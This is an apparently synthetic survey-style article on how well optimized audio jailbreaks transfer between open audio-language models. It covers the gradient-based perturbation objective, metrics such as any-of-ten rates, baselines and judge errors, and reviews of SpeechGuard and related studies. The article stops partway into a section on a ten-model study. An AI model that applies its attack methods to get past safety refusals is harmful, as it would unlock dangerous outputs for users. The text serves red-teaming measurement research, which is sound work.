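# Measured transfer rates of optimized audio jailbreaks between open audio-language models

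## What is an optimized audio jailbreak, and how is its transfer measured?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech without first transcribing it. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. To make an optimized audio jailbreak, an attacker starts with a sound file, usually the harmful request spoken aloud, works out how the model's answer depends on the sound, and adjusts the sound until the model is unlikely to refuse. In a spoken text attack, by contrast, a speech synthesizer reads out a jailbreak written for text, and nobody tunes the sound.

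The tuning requires a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which developers of open models publish. To test transfer, researchers play the finished recording to a different model that was not used in the tuning. Studies report the result as a percentage, which depends heavily on how they count.

### From sound to answer

A recording begins as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. Software converts it into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. The sound then passes through three parts that *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats as standard. The speech encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the speech. The adapter, which the survey calls a projector, converts those vectors into a form the language model can read. The language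 backbone, a model that learned language from text, then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The encoder is often a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. *Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on a speech model of the same name, describes how Whisper's first layers halve the time resolution of the spectrogram and a stack of attention layers then produces 50 vectors per second, working on 30 seconds of sound at a time. The encoder in Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, also started from Whisper's weights. According to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the model takes 16,000 readings per second, computes a 128-band spectrogram column every 10 milliseconds, and pools the encoder's output so that each remaining vector covers about 40 milliseconds. Thirty seconds of speech shrinks from 480,000 readings to 3,000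 spectrogram columns and then to about 750 vectors, which go to the backbone, Qwen-7B.

*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, compresses audio much more. It runs a Whisper encoder alongside BEATs, an encoder for sounds other than speech, and joins their outputs frame by frame. An adapter condenses each third of a second into one vector, so the backbone (Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters) receives only 88 vectors for the same 30 seconds. Tang and colleagues trained only the adapter and a small set of weights added to the backbone, about 0.24% of the whole model, and left both encoders and the backbone's original weights unchanged.

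Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN both pass the backbone continuous vectors, whose values can change by arbitrarily small amounts. (The SALMONN paper calls its vectors "textual tokens", which is a little misleading.) In *SpeechGPT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead encoded speech with HuBERT, assigned each stretch of sound to one of a fixed number of clusters, and kept only the cluster's index number. They added these numbers to the vocabulary of the backbone, LLaMA, so a spoken sentence reaches it as a string of extra "words". Such discrete tokens lose acoustic detail. According to Luo and colleagues, continuous vectors keep more of the nuance in a voice but also leave more room for an attacker.

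Many audio-language models share parts. *Whisper-AuT* (2026), a paper on adapting the Whisper encoder, describes it as the typical audio encoder for these models, though Qwen3-Omni uses one trained from scratch. This sharing is a good reason to suspect that audio made to jailbreak one model might also work on another.

### The optimization

Published attacks differ in detail, but most fit one general formula. Write $x$ for the original sound, $\delta$ for the change the attacker adds to it, and $y$ for the opening words of a compliant answer. The attacker looks for

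$$\max_{\delta}\; P_{\text{surrogate}}(y \mid x+\delta), \qquad \text{with } x+\delta \text{ a valid recording and } \delta \text{ within a chosen limit.}$$

$P$ is the probability that the model begins its answer with $y$. The surrogate is the model whose gradients the attacker uses, and the target is any other model that is later given the finished audio. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) states the objective as minimizing a loss, which is equivalent. *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies the change to the spectrogram instead of the waveform. The limit on $\delta$ also varies. When *AUDIOJAILBREAK* tunes a recording to one particular request, it requires only that the result still be valid audio, so a listener may be able to hear the change.

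Half a minute of sound contains 480,000 readings, so an attacker who changed them one at a time would have to run the model 480,000 times to learn which changes help. A gradient instead gives, for every reading at once, how much and in which direction the probability of $y$ would move if that reading changed slightly. Computing it means working backwards from the answer through the backbone, the adapter and the encoder to the sound, which requires the weights of every part and a smooth response at every step. SpeechGPT's clustering step is not smooth, because a tiny change in the sound either leaves the index number as it was or switches it abruptly to another. For this reason Chen and colleagues, whose transfer test covered ten open models, used the two discrete ones only as targets and not to make audio.

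The formula includes only the surrogate model, so any success on a target model is a by-product of optimizing against the surrogate. It also rewards the first words of an answer regardless of what comes after them.

### Counting successes

The white-box rate is the success rate on the surrogate itself ("white-box" because the attacker can see inside the model). The transfer rate is the success rate on the target. Most requests in a test set draw a refusal when a model hears the plain recording, but some do not, and an answer to one of those is no achievement of the attack. Chen and colleagues leave out requests that succeed without an attack. Call the remaining set $R$, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ on request $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same recording can fail once and work the next time. Chen and colleagues played each recording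 ten times and reported two rates:

$$\text{single-trial rate} = \frac{1}{10\,|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{any-of-ten rate} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } R \text{ with at least one success}}{|R|}$$

Both formulas serve for the white-box rate and the transfer rate alike; only the model that hears the audio changes, and with it the set $R$. Dividing one by the other gives

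$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{transfer rate}}{\text{white-box rate}},$$

the share of the attack's original strength that survives the move. The ratio needs some care, since the surrogate and the target may refuse different requests, and then its two halves describe different test sets.

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the reported result. Without an attack, the surrogate and target both refuse the same 40 of 50 harmful requests. They answer the other 10 every time, with or without an attack. Each optimized recording gets ten attempts on each model. On the surrogate, 320 of the 400 attempts at the refused requests succeed, and 36 of the 40 requests succeed at least once. On the target, 40 of the 400 attempts succeed, spread over 20 requests.

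| Way of counting | White-box rate | Transfer rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trial, refused requests only | 320/400 = 80% | 40/400 = 10% | 0.13 |
| Any-of-ten, refused requests only | 36/40 = 90% | 20/40 = 50% | 0.56 |
| Single-trial, all requests | 420/500 = 84% | 140/500 = 28% | 0.33 |
| Any-of-ten, all requests | 46/50 = 92% | 30/50 = 60% | 0.65 |

The same experiment can therefore support a reported transfer rate of either 10% or 60%. The white-box rate barely changes because it was already high.

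The gap between the two rates also depends on how the successes are spread across requests. With forty requests and ten attempts at each, forty successes give a single-trial rate of 10%. The any-of-ten rate is also 10% if those successes all fall on four requests, but it is 100% if each request succeeds once. In Chen and colleagues' results, the two rates are identical for the targets LLaMA-Omni, BLSP and ICHIGO, as one would expect of models that give the same answer each time they receive the same audio. For those three, the extra nine attempts add no information, and comparing their any-of-ten rates with those of a model that varies its answers is unfair to that model.

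Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published work on text jailbreaks. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The 89% counted a request as broken if any of 392 sampled answers succeeded, while the 31% came from a single answer per request. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the experiment and found that the sampling settings, which control randomness, strongly affected the best-of-many rate but hardly affected the single-answer rate, except at the extreme. So a target's sampling settings can raise its any-of-ten rate even when a typical attempt is no more likely to succeed.

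### Why a baseline is needed

A transfer rate means little without an unoptimized baseline, which measures how often the target model would have answered anyway. The baseline is the success rate of the plain recording, or of the recording with random noise added. Adding noise helps check whether any disturbance of the sound would work as well as an optimized one.

Wang and colleagues tested plain, noisy and optimized recordings on Qwen2-Audio, with one attempt per recording. The plain recordings succeeded 19.23% of the time, those with random noise 21.15%, and the optimized ones 92.31%. These percentages correspond to 20, 22 and 96 of the 104 requests in the test set, which includes requests that Qwen2-Audio answered without an attack. Including those requests hardly matters for this white-box result, because even if all 20 are among the 96 successes, the attack still succeeded on 76 of the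 other 84, or 90%. It would matter more for transfer. If the same audio had reached 25% on another model with a similar baseline, most of those successes would not have been due to the attack.

Leaving out the requests that a target answered at first removes some of this problem, but less than it appears to, because a model that refused a request once may comply on a later attempt. Suppose each of the 40 refused requests in the example has a 5% chance per attempt of succeeding unaltered. Over ten attempts that chance grows to 40%, so an attack that did nothing would be credited with breaking about 16 of the 40. A fair baseline for an any-of-ten rate must therefore also allow ten attempts with the plain recording.

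For text models, repeating a request can greatly raise the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the sampling randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt at the same requests, and 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods it tried. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves very little of the best method's success to attribute to its design.

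### Who decides what counts as a success

A study of any size produces thousands of harmful answers, and people rarely read them all, so a judge labels them instead. The judge is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model prompted to grade answers. Chen and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

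Optimized audio can mislead judges because the optimization rewards only a compliant opening. Wang and colleagues show an answer from Qwen2-Audio that begins by agreeing to help and then gives advice on writing a film script, although the request was for a different kind of script. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer safe. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases would have found none and counted the answer as a successful jailbreak.

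Llama Guard 3 also flags harmless answers. When Chen and colleagues tested it as a defence, it flagged 50% to 100% of the answers they counted as harmless, depending on the version of the attack. These included answers that agreed to help and repeated the request but added nothing. Harmless answers made up only 5% to 20% of the total, so the percentages are based on few cases. Chen and colleagues say they chose the HarmBench classifier partly because its instructions tell it not to count vague or very short answers.

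Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 answers from text models. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general language models prompted as judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have raised their recall. A judge that misses 94% of harmful answers would turn a true success rate of 50% into a measured rate of about 3%.

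Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the general case. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate,

$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. Gao's figures imply an FPR of about 16% for the HarmBench classifier. Put that into the formula, and a true white-box rate of 80% comes out as 81%, while a true transfer rate of 5% comes out as 20%. The transfer ratio rises from 0.06 to 0.25 with no change in what either model said. The 16% is probably too high for a target that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, but the direction of the error holds: false positives do the most damage where real successes are rare, and weak transfer is exactly such a case.

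Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. This works tolerably when harmful answers are about as common as they were in the sample used to measure that precision. But precision falls as harmful answers become rarer, so in the example above the correction would lower the 20% only to 17%, still more than three times the true rate. A study of transfer would do better to have people label a sample of answers from each target.

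Labelling each target separately also matters because a judge may classify one model's style of answer more accurately than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A transfer table uses one judge to compare many models, so differences of that size between targets may come from the judge alone.

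Judge errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, ten attempts give each request an 18% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) warns of this build-up in text attacks that sample many answers. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that judges did on average only slightly better than chance on answers produced under attack. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals, so the finding is weak evidence about a judge's accuracy over all answers. It is relevant to the answers that a judge counts as successes, and when transfer is weak, a few of them can make up the whole rate.

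## Which studies have tested transfer between open speech models, and which have not?

Researchers have published many attacks on audio-language models, but only a few groups have optimized audio on one open model and then tested it on another. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this, in *SpeechGuard*, using closely related models. Chen and colleagues ran the largest such test, on ten models.

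More often, researchers test optimized audio on the same model they used to optimize it. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) did this for three open models, and *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) did it for five. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) attacked four models with JAMA, a method that tunes a text suffix and a recording together. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on twelve models, ten of them open.

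Two other groups optimized audio for purposes other than overcoming a refusal. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2-Audio output phrases they chose. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) made speech models produce no output or carry out a different task from the one requested.

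All of these authors write about transfer, but they mean very different things by it. The table covers the main studies, not every one.

| Study | Open models attacked | Did they play one open model's audio to another? | What "transfer" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | A set of closely related models | Yes | Another model |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten models | Yes | Another model |
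| Kang and colleagues | SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni | No | Text jailbreaks read aloud; SpeechGPT audio played to a closed model |
| Peng and colleagues | Ten models, three of them with gradients | No | Text jailbreaks read aloud; safety training on text that also works for speech |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | No | A new system instruction; playback through a loudspeaker |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio, Granite-Speech | No | Other speech datasets, languages and tasks |
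| Dingeto and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n (two sizes each), Phi-4-Multimodal | No | Models whose gradients the attacker lacks, left to future work |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 3n | No | Whether a model that resists audio-only or text-only attacks also resists joint ones |

### AdvWave and the 96% in JALMBench

AdvWave is the easiest of these attacks to misread, because two different methods share the name. The original one uses gradients. Kang and colleagues had a speech synthesizer read out the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and then optimized the audio separately for each of their three models. They even fitted the answer that the optimization aims for to each model's usual way of replying. Peng and colleagues later ran the gradient method on the same three models with 246 requests. Both sets of results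 are white-box rates:

| Model | Plain speech, Kang and colleagues | Optimized, Kang and colleagues | Plain speech, Peng and colleagues | Optimized, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3% | 60.3% | 20.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 88.4% | 7.3% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 52.3% | 75.1% | 58.9% | 88.2% |

LLaMA-Omni answered more than half of the requests without any attack, so optimization accounts for much less of its high rates than of Qwen2-Audio's. The two groups' results for the same method on the same model also differ by 5 to 13 percentage points, and the groups disagree about which model is easiest to break. They used different requests and judges, and Peng and colleagues dropped the requirement that the added sound pass for ordinary background noise. A transfer ratio that combines a white-box rate from one paper with a transfer rate from another would also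 reflect those differences.

The second method is for models whose gradients the attacker cannot compute. A language model rewrites the request, a speech synthesizer reads the new version aloud, and a judge scores the reply. The rewriter then uses the score to try again, for up to 30 rounds. Only the words change, so this is a spoken text attack. Peng and colleagues used this version for their main comparison because it did better than the gradient version. It succeeded on an average of 96.2% of requests across the twelve models, and on at least 83% for each model.

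AdvWave's 96.2% average is probably the success rate of an attack fitted to each target, with up to 30 attempts per request, rather than a transfer rate. Peng and colleagues report that the attack needed 4.3 rounds on average to succeed, and the rewriter works from a model's replies, so they almost certainly ran the loop separately against each model, though they never state this outright. Either way, the average does not measure the success of optimized audio.

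Their terminology makes the mistake easier to make. They call GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, the "surrogate model", although nobody used its gradients. They also class AdvWave as an "audio-originated" attack and reserve "text-transferred" for four other attacks, which are text jailbreaks read aloud.

Kang and colleagues use "transfer" in a similar way. For their three attacks with names ending in "-Trans", they optimized a jailbreak on a text model and converted it to speech with a synthesizer. AutoDAN-Trans reached 72.3% on Qwen2-Audio but only 0.1% on SpeechGPT. On LLaMA-Omni it reached 24.2%, less than half the rate for plain speech.

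These figures are hard to interpret even as measurements of spoken text attacks. Kang and colleagues chose text models to match the speech models' language backbones, using Llama 2 for SpeechGPT and LLaMA-Omni, and Qwen2 for Qwen2-Audio. But Peng and colleagues list the backbones as LLaMA, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen-7B, which are related to the chosen models but not the same. A failure could therefore come from the change of model, the change from text to speech, or both.

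In one test, Kang and colleagues played recordings optimized on SpeechGPT to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o speech service, and few succeeded. They report no transfer tests between their three open models.

### Transfer that stays within one model

In their section on transferability, Sadasivan and colleagues optimized and tested a noise on the same model, Qwen2-Audio. They optimized the noise to make the model output a short wake phrase, then replaced the system instruction, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, with one that told it to ignore background noise. They report that the noise still produced the phrase 100% of the time.

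This finding is useful for a possible defence, though it rests on one phrase and ten sampled answers. The test is much easier than a change of model, because the speech encoder, adapter and backbone stayed the same. The backbone therefore received the noise as the same vectors as before, with different text beside them.

Sadasivan and colleagues also describe transferring the attack to the real world, which means playing the noise through a laptop speaker and recording it on a phone. Noise that succeeded every time as a digital file failed every time after re-recording, unless the optimization had allowed for distortion. Even noise that still worked after re-recording failed when they changed the recording's sample rate by 20%. They leave transfer across model architectures to future work.

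Ma and colleagues report robust transferability. Their results support this across recordings and tasks, but they all come from Qwen2-Audio, so they are easy to quote out of context. Using one collection of English recordings, they optimized a single 3.2-second sound that silences the model when it comes before any speech. The sound silenced the model on 99.9% of new clips from that collection, 97% to 99% of clips from three others, and 74% of German clips. When they asked the model to identify the speaker's gender instead of transcribing, the sound still silenced it on 85% to 97% of the English clips, depending on the collection.

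Ma and colleagues confusingly assume an attacker who cannot see inside the deployed model, as in a transfer test, but then optimize the sound with that model's own weights. They optimized a separate sound for Granite-Speech, the other model in the study. That sound silenced the model on 98.5% of clips when it picked the likeliest token at each step, but on only 46% when it used beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and compares them. Changing the decoding method alone therefore cut the white-box rate by more than half. Ma and colleagues say they worked mainly on Qwen2-Audio and expect similar models to be vulnerable too, which is a prediction about new attacks on those models, not about reusing the same sound.

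*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), tests whether an audio edit that works for one request also works for others, which is a different question from transfer between models. The attack uses no gradients. It makes random edits to a spoken request, such as changes in speed, pitch or background noise, until the model answers one version. No edit worked for more than 4% of the other requests.

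Peng and colleagues tried 600 edited versions of each request and got an average success rate of 88.9% across their twelve models. The two results are compatible because a request counts as a success if any of its 600 versions works. A high best-of-600 rate gives no reason to expect that a particular recording will work on another request, let alone on another model.

### Recordings that nobody played to a second model

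JAMA's design is closer to that of a transfer study. Krishnan and colleagues optimized each suffix and recording on eight requests and tested the pair on 480 others, which measures how well one attack carries over to new requests. They did this separately for each of their four models and report no test of one model's attack on another. They also examined whether a model's defences against attacks through text alone, or through audio alone, carry over to attacks through both at once, and found that they often do not. Joint optimization raised success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 20.

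They found that optimized audio alone, produced with the method from *"I am bad"* (Gupta et al., 2025), was consistently weaker than an optimized text suffix alone. A cross-model test of the joint attack would therefore need to report results for the audio and the suffix separately, since the suffix might account for most of any success.

In an appendix on failed experiments, Krishnan and colleagues report that, before turning to optimization, they combined handwritten jailbreaks with silence or random noise. This worked well on Qwen2-Audio, but none of the results carried over to other models such as Google's Gemini. They give no rates and had not optimized the audio, so this is anecdotal evidence about a different kind of attack.

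Dingeto and colleagues had the best material for a transfer test. They took a harmless spoken question about the weather and altered the recording so that the model gives a harmful answer to a question nobody asked aloud. This would almost remove the baseline problem, since a model that hears the unaltered recording will talk about the weather. If an altered recording drew the intended harmful answer from a second model, the optimization would be the only plausible cause. Their five models include two sizes each of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, and two models from one family seem a natural place to look for transfer first.

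Dingeto and colleagues report no cross-model test of their attack and leave the matter to future work. They optimize each recording to reproduce an answer that the surrogate wrote at an earlier stage, on the theory that a model is easier to steer towards its own style. If they are right, the attack may transfer less well, because another model might be harder to steer towards the same text.

Their white-box results also suggest how large a transfer effect would have to be to be trusted. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, the average success rate over the five models was 46.4% according to StrongREJECT, a grading scheme they ran with GPT-4o as judge, and 74.8% according to Llama Guard 3. Their other test set had only 23 requests, so each request changed the rate by more than four points.

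The missing tests would have taken little computation, because a transfer test only requires the second model to answer a finished recording. Optimizing the audio takes much longer. Dingeto and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per request on a high-end graphics processor. A group that has optimized audio for $n$ models can play each model's recordings to all the others, which gives $n(n-1)$ transfer rates. That would have been six rates each for the jailbreaks of Kang and colleagues and the gradient-based part of JALMBench, 12 for Krishnan and colleagues, and 20 for Dingeto and colleagues, or 44 in all. Some of the 44 would have given direct evidence about how shared parts affect transfer, since Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni both use Whisper large-v3 as their speech encoder.

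Dingeto and colleagues motivate their work with a scenario in which a viral video's soundtrack compromises millions of devices at once. They did not measure transfer between models, which the attack would need unless all the devices ran the same one.

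## What did the first test, on closely related models, find?

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested four speech models that their team at Amazon had built. They optimized audio on each model and played it to the other three. The attacks succeeded on 93% to 97% of recordings on the model they were optimized on, but on only 0% to 19.5% on the others, which is less transfer than one might have expected between such closely related models.

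### Four models around one encoder

All four models follow an Amazon design described in *SpeechVerse* (2024). The speech encoder is a 300-million-parameter Conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution. Amazon trained it on 300,000 hours of English speech by having it predict masked parts of the signal, so it is not a version of Whisper. The encoder produces 25 vectors per second, and an adapter made of two convolutional layers halves that number. The backbone therefore receives about 375 vectors for thirty seconds of speech, half as many as in Qwen2-Audio.

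Peri and colleagues left the encoder and the backbone's original weights unchanged. They trained the adapter (a small set of weights added to the backbone) and the weights that determine how much each layer of the encoder contributes to its output. All four models therefore have the same encoder, but each combines the encoder's layers in its own proportions.

Two of the four models are built on Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and two on Mistral-7B. All four were trained on the same kind of material, 160,000 spoken questions with written answers, some of them meant to teach safe behaviour. Before that, S-FlanT5-ASR, S-Mistral and S-Mistral-FT learned to transcribe speech ("ASR" stands for automatic speech recognition), but S-FlanT5 did not. For S-Mistral-FT, the team had also tuned Mistral on safe answers to written requests. Neither backbone had received explicit safety training from its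 developer, so the four models probably learned to refuse from much the same examples.

The team built the test set from 390 harmful questions, keeping the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen American English speakers read them aloud, and the team prepared each question at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings. The two versions of a question are likely to succeed or fail together, so the set provides less information than 360 different questions would.

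Claude 2.1, a language model from Anthropic, judged the answers. It counted an answer as a success only if it was both unsafe and relevant to the question, which was sensible because the models often misheard what a speaker had asked. Against 100 answers that the researchers labelled themselves, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 80%. In a 2025 follow-up, *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues compared a similar judge with human labels on another 100 answers and found that it caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. If the SpeechGuard judge missed as many, the true success rates are higher than reported, but this would bias the comparison between transferred audio and noise only if the judge missed more unsafe answers for one than for the other.

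### The transfer rates

The table gives every rate as a share of the recordings that the target refused when they were unaltered. The bold figures are white-box rates, and the last two columns show the unoptimized baseline, which is random noise in this test. The bottom row is SpeechGPT, the only model in the test from outside Amazon.

| Target | Audio from S-FlanT5 | Audio from S-FlanT5-ASR | Audio from S-Mistral | Audio from S-Mistral-FT | Noise at 30 dB | Noise at 60 dB |
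|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | **93.4%** | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| S-FlanT5-ASR | 6.0% | **95.2%** | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| S-Mistral | 17.8% | 14.2% | **96.6%** | 19.5% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 11.6% | 6.6% | 11.9% | **97.0%** | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| SpeechGPT | 6.3% | 10.4% | not reported | not reported | 20.3% | 22.2% |

Peri and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 10% in their abstract, but the twelve rates between their own models average 8.0%. Weighting them by the number of recordings would lower that slightly, so 10% looks like generous rounding. The rates also varied widely by target model. Audio optimized on other models worked on S-Mistral 14% to 20% of the time and on S-FlanT5 less than 4% of the time.

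Peri and colleagues point out that the Flan-T5 models were more resistant than the Mistral models, even to audio optimized on another Flan-T5 model. White-box attacks on the Flan-T5 models also needed up to about twice as many optimization steps. The highest transfer rate, 19.5%, was between the two Mistral models, but audio from S-FlanT5 reached 17.8% on the same target.

### Was it better than noise?

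The decibel figures express the ratio of the speech's energy to the energy of whatever was added to it, so a higher number means a quieter addition. At 30 dB the noise has a thousandth of the speech's energy, and at 60 dB it has a millionth. The optimized changes averaged 62 to 68 dB, so the 60 dB noise is closer to them in loudness.

However, the numbers of tries do not match. Peri and colleagues added fresh noise to each recording three times and counted a success if any of the three answers was unsafe and relevant. They don't mention repeating this for transferred audio, which apparently got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in work on text jailbreaks.

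The bias can at least be bounded. Write $p_3$ for the reported any-of-three rate and $p_1$ for the average success rate of a single try with noise. Each recording that counts as a success succeeded on at least one try and at most three, so

$$\frac{p_3}{3} \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; p_3.$$

The lower bound applies if every successful recording worked only once, and the upper bound if the same recordings worked every time.

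The correction hardly matters when S-Mistral is the target. Transferred audio succeeded on roughly 41 to 57 of about 292 recordings, while noise succeeded on 8 to 10 even with its extra tries. This is the study's best evidence that optimized audio can transfer from one model to another.

The results for S-Mistral-FT are less clear. Of the 302 recordings it had refused, audio from S-FlanT5 succeeded on 35 (11.6%) and audio from S-FlanT5-ASR on 20 (6.6%), compared with 22 for the louder noise and 15 for the quieter noise. By these counts, S-FlanT5 did somewhat better than noise and S-FlanT5-ASR did about as well. But the noise counts combine three tries per recording, which biases the published comparison against transfer. A single try with noise would have succeeded between 1.7% and 7.3% of the time, depending on the noise level and how the successes were spread across the tries. Both surrogates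 comfortably beat the low end of that range, but S-FlanT5-ASR does not beat the high end. Calculating the size of the bias would require the results of the three separate tries, not just the combined rate.

Very few recordings worked on the two Flan-T5 targets. Audio made on one of them did somewhat better than noise on the other (13 and 21 successes out of about 351 recordings), while audio made on the Mistral models did about as well as noise.

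Peri and colleagues also tested whether alterations worked on new recordings with the same model. They tried ten alterations on each recording, all of which had worked on other recordings, cutting or repeating them to fit its length. They counted a success if any of the ten worked. Success rates ranged from 5.1% to 8.2%. On S-Mistral-FT the rate was 7.9%, barely above the 7.3% for the louder noise, even though the noise had only three tries. So these alterations depended heavily on the recording as well as the model, though cutting or repeating them may have made them less effective.

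### SpeechGPT

SpeechGPT shares neither the encoder nor the backbone of the Amazon models. It also gave many unsafe or irrelevant answers to the unaltered recordings, so only 158 of the 360 were used in the test. Audio from S-FlanT5 succeeded on 6.3% of these and audio from S-FlanT5-ASR on 10.4%, while noise succeeded on 20.3% and 22.2%.

The three tries given to noise could account for its whole advantage over transferred audio on SpeechGPT. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed on every recording, any-of-three rates of 20.3% and 22.2% would correspond to single-try rates of 7.3% and 8.0%. One transfer rate is below both of those single-try rates and the other is above both. The two surrogates differ by only six or seven recordings, too few to rank them.

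Noise at 30 dB has a thousand times the energy of noise at 60 dB, but it did no better on SpeechGPT, which suggests that the noise itself wasn't overcoming the refusals. More likely, SpeechGPT's refusals were unstable, and almost any new version of a recording gave it another chance to comply. Playing the plain recording three more times would have tested this, but Peri and colleagues report no such baseline. Either way, their results give no sign that the optimization itself had any effect on SpeechGPT. They tested SpeechGPT only with audio from the two Flan-T5 surrogates, not with audio from the Mistral models.

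### Stopping at the first success

The attack may have kept transfer rates down by ending the optimization of each recording as soon as the surrogate gave an answer that the judge classified as unsafe and relevant (a second model filtered out gibberish). Such a recording may have been barely enough to make the surrogate comply, and a model with a slightly different threshold could still refuse. This is an inference, because Peri and colleagues report no transfer test with audio optimized beyond the first success.

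Research on other kinds of model makes this plausible. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), a study of attacks on classifiers, describes it as widely accepted that attacks pushing a classifier to high confidence in the wrong answer transfer better than attacks making the smallest change that works. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open text models, collecting ten answers per prompt from each model. A prompt's average score on one model helped predict whether it would work on another, most reliably when the two models represented text in similar ways. Early stopping requires only one harmful answer, which is weak evidence of a high average score.

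SpeechGuard's own defence experiment is consistent with this. When the team added 60 dB noise to the finished attacks before playing them to the models they were made for, success fell from between 90% and 94% to between 3% and 8%. Attacks that fail on their original model after such a faint disturbance are unlikely to work on a different one. They could also be fragile because their alterations are so quiet, regardless of when the optimization stopped. In a separate test on S-FlanT5-ASR, attacks designed to withstand a stronger noise defence still succeeded 68.2% of the time, but their alterations had to be far louder, at about 10 dB.

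The stopping rule also affects the white-box rates, but in the opposite direction. The judge examined up to 100 answers per recording during optimization, and a single false positive would end the run, count towards the white-box rate and leave a recording that had never broken a refusal. The average transfer rate of 8.0% is about 0.08 times the average white-box rate of 95.6%, but this ratio probably understates how much of the attack's strength transferred, because it compares one try with as many as 100.

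### What four in-house models can show

The four Amazon models share an encoder, so a difference in encoders cannot explain why attacks transferred to S-Mistral so much more often than to S-FlanT5. The low rates also show that a shared encoder was not enough for strong transfer. The study cannot show how much the shared encoder helped. That would require a model that differs only in its encoder, but SpeechGPT also differs in its backbone, training data and use of discrete tokens.

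Peri and colleagues call their setting "grey-box" because an attacker who builds the surrogate with the same methods and data as the target knows a lot about the target. Models from unrelated developers might well have less in common. The team also withheld the models and training data for fear of misuse, so outsiders cannot replay the recordings, add the missing tries or run the optimization for longer. The follow-up by Alexos and colleagues covered only white-box attacks and reported no new transfer rates. Chen and colleagues later studied ten models whose weights anyone can download.

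## What did the largest test, across ten open models, find?

Chen and colleagues optimized audio on eight open models and played each recording to nine others. On average, a transferred recording drew a harmful answer on about 14% of attempts, compared with 70% on the model it was made for. If a request counts as broken when any of ten attempts works, the averages are about 27% and 81%. Individual transfer rates range from 0% to 100%, but some of the highest come from very few requests, and the 100% rate is almost certainly based on just three.

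### How the test worked

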